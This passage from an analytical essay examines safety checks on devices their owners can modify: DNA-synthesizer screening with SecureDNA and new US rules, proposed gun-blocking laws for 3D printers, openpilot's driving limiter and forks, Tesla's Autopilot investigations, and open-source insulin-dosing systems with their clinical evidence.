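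The database receives a fingerprint of each piece but can't be used to test guesses about what the piece is without the key servers. If the operators of enough key servers colluded with the database's operator, they could reconstruct *k* and test guesses themselves, so it matters that independent organisations run the servers. Customers also have to trust whoever compiles the list, as in the dispute over Apple's scanner.

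Apple hid the result of each comparison from the phone, but a synthesizer needs the result to refuse a job. A customer could therefore learn parts of the list by submitting one sequence after another. SecureDNA limits the number of queries to make this harder.

### Tests and a security review

SecureDNA can check any sequence of 30 or more base pairs. A base pair is a base and its partner on the opposite strand. The designers tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes the service as running in near real time, so the delay is a minor problem for a connected machine.

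Pure coincidence should almost never set off an alarm. There are 4³⁰ possible sequences of 30 bases, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If the list had a billion entries (an invented figure), the expected number of accidental matches among 67 million random pieces would be

67,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 4³⁰ ≈ 0.06

But real DNA isn't random, and harmless organisms share stretches of it with dangerous relatives, so whoever compiles the list has to leave those stretches out. A test on ordinary orders can show whether they have succeeded, but not how many dangerous orders the system would miss. Gammack warns that comparison with known threats becomes less reliable when AI designs the sequences, and Monrad and colleagues say many current screening methods may need patches for this reason.

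The security review found that SecureDNA's servers did not verify the identity of the machine querying them, although the machine could verify theirs. This undermined the query limit that protects the list. The reviewers also found that the system couldn't detect changes to the database's answers within an established connection, because the answers weren't firmly tied to their queries. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the identification problem. Neither weakness broke the blinding method itself, but the system's security also depends on the engineering around that method.

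### What the laboratory can still change

SecureDNA hides the list from the customer and the order from the service, but it doesn't control the machine. The servers check whatever sequence they receive and have no way to verify that the machine will make that sequence or act on the result. The review notes that someone who buys their own machine can avoid the screening. The screening therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

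The manufacturer can make this harder by putting the final check next to the parts that control the chemistry. A protected chip there would start a job only if it had a signed approval for that exact sequence. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a think-tank report, analyses the machines' components and likely attackers, and proposes technical protections and new rules. Few people seem to be working on the problem. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time".

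Screening counts as restraint under the secret-switch test from the first section, because a laboratory that turned it off would mainly endanger other people. The maker also has less power over the owner than Riot has over *Valorant* players, who lose access to Riot's servers if they remove Vanguard. A synthesizer can in principle work without the maker's servers. If it needs cartridges that only the maker sells, the maker could stop supplying them, but the owner could still use those already in the laboratory.

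A machine without an internet connection can't screen a sequence with SecureDNA, so its maker must decide whether it refuses the job (fails closed) or starts it anyway (fails open). Refusing seems acceptable in most cases because a researcher, unlike a driver who needs the brakes, can usually wait a day. Some laboratories keep their equipment offline to protect trade secrets, but they could screen planned sequences on another computer and carry the signed approvals to the machine.

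### The American policy of November 2026

American rules used to rely heavily on voluntary action. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises US health department guidance, which recommends that makers of benchtop machines check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers. In 2024, the White House issued a framework for federally funded research. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* explains that the framework set no mandatory rules for anyone else. President Trump ordered a replacement by August 2025.

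The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Laboratories with federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
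- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and test the screening services, which will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, also gives the machine's owner a reason to leave the check alone. A violation can cost an institution its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university has far more to lose than a researcher could gain by altering a machine. The policy doesn't apply to private companies with no federal grants, so they have less reason to leave the check alone.

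In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports several scientists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, called the policy a good start but objected to its 50-base minimum, which is less strict than the 30 bases SecureDNA can handle. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

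Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded work. NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier and every maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The industry has reason to agree, since a law would stop less careful competitors from undercutting companies that screen. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials made a similar request in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026).

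### Britain and the European Union

In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance that asks both DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines to screen. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 that would also cover sellers of benchtop machines. The rules are part of a broader biotechnology bill, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

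American rules may affect screening abroad before other countries finish their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. This seems more likely for makers of benchtop synthesizers than for companies that sell DNA. A manufacturer would probably rather build one model with screening than maintain a second without it, whereas a DNA company can easily screen only its American orders.

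### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Several American states want 3D printers to carry out a similar check. WTOP News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) describes the plan behind the New York and California measures, in which the printer or its software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject any that are too similar.

| State | Status in late 2026 | When printers would have to comply |
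|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed in May 2026 | 2029, or later if an expert panel decides it isn't yet feasible |
| California | Signed on 26 September 2026 | A year after the state issues technical rules, which may never happen |
| Washington and Colorado | Proposed | Not settled |

California's law is much weaker than the original bill. Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026) describes how the first version would have banned the sale of any printer that wasn't on a state list. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) examined in June still required manufacturers to attest that each printer had the blocking technology. (This attestation was a form that a company fills in, not a signed measurement from the hardware.)

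According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the final law instead depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. Once the standard is published, the state's justice department must decide whether it shows that blocking is technically feasible. If it does, the department has up to 24 months to issue rules, and the sales restriction begins a year later. If the standard arrived in mid-2029, the restriction might not begin until about mid-2032. The department may stop looking for a standard if none has been published by 1 July 2029.

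### The sponsors' case

Supporters want to stop people from making "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers and require no background check to assemble. According to federal figures cited by WTOP News, police linked about 1,600 privately made guns to crimes and passed them on to federal authorities in 2017, compared with nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many came from 3D printers, so they are weak evidence for regulating printers in particular. Police say a 3D-printed gun was probably the weapon in the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

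CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) notes that California already makes it a crime to help somebody manufacture a gun illegally, including with a 3D printer. But the police usually find out only after the gun exists, and a block in the printer would act before then. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, says the technology is mature and ready for this use.

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told reporters that his association supports the New York and California legislation but that "it's not going to work".

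### False alarms and open-source firmware

Matching is harder for a 3D printer than for a DNA synthesizer. SecureDNA looks for exact matches between strings of letters, and its designers can choose strings that harmless organisms don't share. Gun parts include tubes, springs and brackets, and many ordinary machines have similarly shaped parts. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that a printer could mistake these ordinary parts for gun components.

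The number of mistakes could be large even at a low error rate. WTOP News gives an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If 3 million printers each made one harmless object a day and the software wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of them, the result would be

3,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000 wrongly rejected jobs a day

When screening flags an order at a DNA synthesis company, staff can ask the customer what it is for. A 3D printer in someone's garage has no staff to do this, so either the owner can override the block, which defeats its purpose, or someone else has to handle appeals. An engineer who has to wait for permission to print a replacement bracket might reasonably buy a different printer.

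Choosing where to run the comparison is also hard. A printer that costs a few hundred dollars may lack the computing power to compare shapes with a large library. A remote service could do it, but would receive people's designs, including inventors' unpublished work. SecureDNA's blinding wouldn't solve this in its present form, because it only tests whether two values are equal, and this comparison has to detect similar shapes.

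Many owners replace the firmware, the software built into the printer, with open-source versions to fix faults or add features. The EFF objected that California's original bill, by making it a misdemeanour to disable or bypass the block, would effectively have criminalised the use of third-party open-source firmware. Without such a ban, an owner could remove the check by replacing the firmware, but the ban would restrict thousands of harmless modifications to prevent a few dangerous ones.

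The New York law also raises a free speech question. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* asks whether the code in a gun blueprint is closer to protected speech or to a firearm component. It notes that the Supreme Court didn't settle this when it considered rules for kits of gun parts.

The case for screening seems much stronger for DNA synthesizers than for 3D printers. The possible harm is far greater, and the machines are specialised equipment that laboratories buy from identifiable makers. A block on 3D printers might still stop someone who downloads a gun design and tries to print it on an unmodified machine. But California exempts existing printers, so even this effect would take years to build up.

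## Driving assistance and insulin dosing on devices their owners modify

A DNA synthesizer can wait for a distant server to approve a job, but a car that is steering itself can't. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If it sent each camera image to a server and the answer took 200 milliseconds to come back, the car would by then have moved

27.8 × 0.2 ≈ 5.6 metres

which is more than the length of most cars. The server would also need time for its calculations, and a tunnel could cut the connection altogether. The model that steers therefore has to run in the car, where the owner can get at it.

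Automated insulin delivery runs locally to guard against lost connections rather than delay. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and an automated system adjusts the flow from a pump they wear according to readings from a glucose sensor. The readings typically come five minutes apart, so a delay of 200 milliseconds makes no difference. But if the internet failed for eight hours overnight, a system that depended on a server could not respond to 96 readings in a row while its user slept.

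### How openpilot divides the work

openpilot is open-source driving assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver stays responsible and has to be ready to take over. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* describes the product as a camera device for about $1,000 that plugs into the electronics of more than 350 car models.

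| Part | What it does | May owners change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Works out from camera images where the car should go | Yes |
| Driver monitoring | Watches the driver through a second camera and sounds an alert if they seem distracted | Not in ways that weaken it |
| Panda | Limits or blocks commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes | Comma advises against it, and modified versions must pass its tests |

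The panda is a small separate controller between openpilot's main computer and the car's own network. Comma put the limits in a much simpler program that doesn't depend on the driving model. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog, and *opendbc*, the guide to the code that includes these limits, explain how it works:

1. When the panda starts, it sends nothing to the car until the main computer selects a set of safety rules.
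2. The driver turns on cruise control, and the panda begins to let openpilot's commands through.
3. The panda applies limits to those commands, so that the car can't change course too quickly for the driver to react.
4. If the driver presses the brake or cancels cruise control, the panda immediately blocks further control commands.

Comma's automated tests run every line of the limiter's code and cover each supported type of car. That comes much closer to Anderson's third requirement, a mechanism small enough to test completely, than any monitor built on a neural network. (Running every line isn't the same as trying every situation, of course.)

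Comma's *Safety* page gives a figure for the steering limit. At the maximum allowed steering, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. An alert driver can correct that, but *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervised driving, points out that reaction times range from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds when the situation needs thought. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance grows with the square of the time *t* in seconds:

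distance = 1 metre × (*t* / 0.9)²

After two seconds, the car would be almost five metres off course, more than the width of a lane. The limiter therefore protects people only if the driver is paying attention, and openpilot relies on driver monitoring for that. But driver monitoring runs on the main computer and uses its own neural network. According to the blog post, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, which is true of the panda but not of driver monitoring.

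There is a little evidence that the monitoring changes drivers' behaviour. In 2026, comma improved its phone detection and compared 71 devices before and after the change. Afterwards, drivers used their phones significantly less while openpilot was on. These drivers were running development versions of the software, so they may not be typical, and comma measured the change with its own model.

### Comma's rules for modified versions

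Comma invites owners to change most of openpilot. The blog post lists the driving model, the interface, the tuning, the device hardware and the sensors as parts owners can change, but asks them to leave the panda and the driver monitoring alone. Much of the product depends on this openness, since volunteers wrote most of the support for individual car models.

Many owners install a fork, a modified copy of openpilot that somebody else maintains. The *Safety* page forbids forks from weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the limiter's code can't use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep comma's full set of safety tests, add tests for its changes, and pass them all. Comma bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

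Some forks repeat these rules to their own users. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* rules out any change that stops the brake pedal from switching off openpilot's speed control, or that switches speed control back on when the driver releases the pedal. Other forks accept comma's ban. Apilot, whose developer modified the panda's code, tells users that comma has listed it as unsafe and will ban their devices if they upload data, and that they are responsible for any accident.

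Comma's ban has little effect because openpilot runs in the car, so a banned owner loses comma's online services but can still use the modified software on the road. Riot's bans are much more effective because a banned *Valorant* player can no longer join ranked matches. Comma's bans also stop the company from receiving data from the cars it has most reason to worry about.

An owner needs some skill to change the limiter, but no secret information. The released version of the panda's software disables a mode that lets all commands through, but the *opendbc* guide explains that anyone who wants this mode can compile and install their own build. So the panda isn't tamper-proof in Anderson's sense. It protects against errors in the driving model and against owners who change the model without changing the limiter.

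### Crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency knew of five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring 11. The agency has confirmed that comma's system, openpilot, was on in several of the crashes, and says it may not have detected the vehicles or responded adequately. The agency also quotes comma's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have", although the fine print requires an alert driver.

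Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 running a fork called FrogPilot hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. Comma's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control.

It is not yet clear whether the modifications to FrogPilot had anything to do with the crash. The investigators still have to establish which hardware and software were active in each of the five cases.

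Even an unmodified panda can't prevent this kind of crash, because it can only block dangerous commands, not supply missing ones. The blog post says that in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". When the car is heading towards a parked police car, that's true only if the driver brakes.

The limits also restrict how hard openpilot can brake. In 2018, comma capped braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. The distance a car needs to stop from speed *v* with constant braking *a* is

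*v*² / 2*a*

Braking to a stop from 100 km/h takes about 110 metres at comma's cap, compared with 48 metres for hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. The cap is sensible because a false alarm that stopped the car abruptly on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash. But it means openpilot has to recognise a stopped vehicle early, or the driver has to brake.

If NHTSA finds a defect, fixing it could be difficult. Comma can publish a corrected version, but the maintainers of each fork would have to adopt it and the owners would have to install it.

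### Tesla's locked system

Tesla controls the software in its cars and can send a correction to all of them over the air. This makes recalls much easier, but Tesla's record doesn't show that a closed system solves the problem of inattentive drivers.

For years, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention mainly by checking whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. Some drivers found this easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023), and Teslas kept crashing into emergency vehicles parked on highways. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes and set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't relevant. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

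Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to strengthen the checks on drivers. Four months later, NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether the fix was good enough. Cars with the update had crashed, and Weatherbed reported that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could reverse it. Tesla had the technical means to lock these settings but left some of the choice to drivers.

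A second investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more ambitious system, which still needs an attentive driver. The system relies on cameras, and in October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how well it works in fog, glare and other poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency moved to a more detailed stage to test whether the system detects when its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Newsday reported that NHTSA was examining nine crashes and that the case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. According to CBT News, Tesla's update for this problem might have affected only three of the nine. NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations, and in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) it asked Tesla how well the system recognises and follows signals, signs and lane markings.

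Manufacturers don't always know when their systems fail, even though they control the software. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data may have led it to under-report crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites federal investigators who found that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from social media, two weeks after it happened, and of another after a month, when the investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time, but hadn't designed the collection to report crashes.

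Many drivers don't seem to mind being monitored. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that monitors the driver for distraction and drowsiness, and 87 percent said they drove with it on every time or most times. Such a check still misses the minority who turn it off, and they may well be the ones who most need it.

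### How patients took over their insulin pumps

Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness or die, while too little damages the body over years and can kill within days. Before automation, people with type 1 diabetes had to work out their doses many times a day and wake at night when an alarm sounded.

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, worried about sleeping through the alarm on her glucose sensor. In 2013, she and Scott Leibrand got the readings off the device and built a louder alarm. They then added a program that predicted her glucose levels and recommended what to do. To let the program adjust her insulin automatically, they needed a pump that would take commands from a computer. Some older Medtronic pumps accepted radio commands with very little security, and another developer, Ben West, had worked out how to send them. By the end of 2014, Lewis had a working automated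 system. The group published its design in 2015 as OpenAPS. Other volunteers wrote Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS for Android phones.

The patients' slogan was "We are not waiting". The first commercial system that automatically adjusted background insulin both up and down came nearly two years after Lewis's, with US approval in September 2016.

Their method depended on a security flaw. In June 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, warned that someone nearby could use the same radio commands to change a patient's insulin dose, and Medtronic recalled the pumps. Some patients had been buying these models second-hand because the flaw let them control the pumps. A manufacturer can avoid this conflict by giving owners a secure way to send commands, and later home-built systems work with pumps that have encrypted Bluetooth connections.

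### What limits the dose

The calculation in a home-built system runs on a phone or a small computer that the patient carries. It needs no internet connection. The OpenAPS algorithm, which AndroidAPS also uses, mainly adjusts the basal rate, the steady background flow of insulin. By default, it can't set a rate above

min(*M*, 3 × highest scheduled rate of the day, 4 × rate scheduled for now)

where *M* is a maximum that the patient chooses.

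Suppose a patient's normal schedule is one unit an hour all day and *M* is five. The highest rate the algorithm can set is three units an hour. It normally sets a temporary rate for 30 minutes and renews or changes it when new readings arrive. If the phone's battery dies just after the algorithm sets the highest rate, the pump delivers 1.5 units over the next half hour instead of 0.5, then returns to the normal schedule by itself. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the failure causes an extra drop of at most 50 mg/dL. That drop would be harmless from 250 mg/dL but dangerous from 100, though the algorithm would set such a high rate only if it estimated that glucose was high.

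A wrong sensor reading is therefore more dangerous than a dead battery, because the algorithm can keep renewing the high rate. OpenAPS separately limits how much extra insulin may be active in the body at one time, and it cancels a raised rate when the latest reading is more than about 12 minutes old. These checks can't catch every error. In May 2019, the FDA described a case in which an unauthorised dosing system gave a patient too much insulin after the patient's unauthorised software repeatedly reported falsely high glucose.

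When automation stops, the pump falls back to its own schedule and delivers insulin at the rate the patient would have had without automation, which is not exactly failing open or failing closed. This fallback is better than a car's, because a pump on its normal schedule can usually run for hours without attention, while a car whose steering assistance stops in a bend needs a driver within about a second.

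Patients who build the software can change any of its limits. The limits count as protection under the secret-switch test from the first section, because a patient who removed them would mainly endanger themselves.

### The CREATE trial and other evidence

For years, most of the evidence for home-built systems came from enthusiasts who reported their own results. The CREATE trial in New Zealand was a much stronger test. Burnside, Lewis, Crocket and colleagues published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022 as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*.

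The trial randomly assigned 97 people, about half of them children, to two groups for 24 weeks. Both groups used a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but only one had automated dosing, through a version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| | Open-source automation | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 53 |
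| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range in the last two weeks | 71.2% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the gap was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Children and adults benefited similarly. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that they needed someone else's help. Two people left the automated group because of connection problems.

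In a 2023 follow-up study, the comparison group switched to the automated system, and the group's time in the target glucose range rose from about 55 to 69 percent.

The trial shows convincingly that the algorithm works, but it says less about home modification. The researchers supplied the same equipment to everyone and trained them to use it, whereas patients at home assemble their own systems from whatever pumps and sensors they can get. The comparison was also with no automation, so the trial can't show whether patients' software is better than a commercial system. (Lewis, who helped to create OpenAPS, was one of the investigators.)

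Nor could a trial of this size rule out rare disasters. If each of 44 people had a 6.6 percent chance of a severe event, the chance of seeing none would still be

(1 − 0.066)⁴⁴ ≈ 5 percent

so the true risk over 24 weeks could have been several percent without showing up.

A larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum et al., 2021), tracked 558 new Loop users, who had actually built their own systems, for six months. Average time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Severe hypoglycaemia fell from an annual rate of 181 events per 100 people in the three months before the study to 18.7 during it. There was no comparison group, and people who build their own medical software are probably unusually careful about their diabetes; the participants were already doing better than most patients before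 they started.

### How the FDA cleared patients' work

Home-built insulin-dosing projects publish source code and instructions, and each patient builds the app. This makes the projects less likely to fall under the FDA's rules, which apply to companies that distribute medical devices, but it excludes people who can't do the technical work or whose doctors won't support using a home-built app.

Tidepool, a non-profit company, set out to turn Loop into an ordinary product. The FDA had already created separate categories for sensors, pumps and dosing software that can work with other companies' equipment, so Tidepool could apply for the software alone, without building a pump. It applied at the end of 2020, using data from the study of Loop's users as part of its evidence. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

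The clearance covers a particular version from Tidepool, which had to document its testing, restrict the settings users can choose, and take responsibility for complaints and corrections. A patient who changes the original Loop code gets none of these assurances.

Sequel Med Tech's twiist, the first pump to offer Tidepool's software commercially, reached American patients in July 2025, more than ten years after Lewis first connected a pump to a computer. Patients who built Loop at home had been using it for most of that time.

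### Who bears the risk

An adult who changes the limits on an insulin pump chooses the risk and suffers most of the harm. But a driver whose glucose falls too low can hit someone else, and parents who build a system for a child choose that risk for the child. Parents already decide how much insulin a young child gets, though, and they have strong reasons to want the limits to work.

A car owner exposes other people to risks they never agreed to. The people killed in the Louisiana crash were passengers, and a police officer might also have died if one had been sitting in the patrol car. Passengers could ask what software a car is running, but few would know to, and other road users can't ask. The driver shares the danger and so has some reason to be careful, but drivers who turn off an annoying alert probably don't expect to crash.

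Driver monitoring is therefore partly protection and partly restraint under the secret-switch test. Drivers who turn it off endanger themselves and everyone around them.

The two cases differ more clearly in their risks than in how American law treats them. Federal law bans manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from disabling a car's required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't apply to private owners working on their own cars. Much of what those owners change is left to state laws and liability for accidents.

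### How much an owner should be free to change

The insulin systems are the best argument for a right to modify. Patients built a working system before the industry sold one, and a regulator later accepted their design. A rule that only manufacturers may modify a pump's controls would have delayed that, and some people would have had more dangerous nights in the meantime. Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes and lets owners keep a device working after its maker stops supporting it. Owners also have an ordinary consumer interest in modification. TechRadar's reviewer cancelled a $500-a-year subscription to Ford's system after buying a comma device, but admitted feeling "very uneasy" that strangers on the internet had written its software.

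In 2015, the Library of Congress changed US copyright rules to let owners bypass software locks on their vehicles for repair and lawful modification. Safety and emissions laws still apply.

The case for locking safety functions is that an owner can easily make a change that seems to work but fails only in rare situations. A driver who weakens the attention alerts will probably have hundreds of uneventful trips without learning how the car behaves when a police car is parked in the lane. A large manufacturer can at least collect data on such situations from millions of cars, though Tesla and Ford haven't always done this well.

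For cars on public roads, it seems reasonable to lock the limiter and the driver monitoring and leave the rest open. Openpilot's community could still do most of what it does now. But a permanent lock would prevent volunteers from adding new brands of car, because each brand needs its own limiter code. Comma, or preferably an independent body, could test new limiter code and sign the versions that pass, and the panda would run only signed versions.

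A determined owner could still replace the panda with a different controller, because the car's network would accept its commands too. Carmakers can prevent this by making the network reject commands that lack a cryptographic signature, as some newer Toyotas do. However, this also blocks every version of openpilot, including those with all safety checks intact.

Fixed limits suit insulin dosing less well than steering, because insulin needs vary much more between people than the amount of steering a driver can safely correct. A small child may use ten units a day and a large adult well over fifty, so a maximum that protects the child could leave the adult with far too little insulin. Each patient therefore needs their own limit, and the patient or a parent is in the best position to set it, with a doctor's advice.
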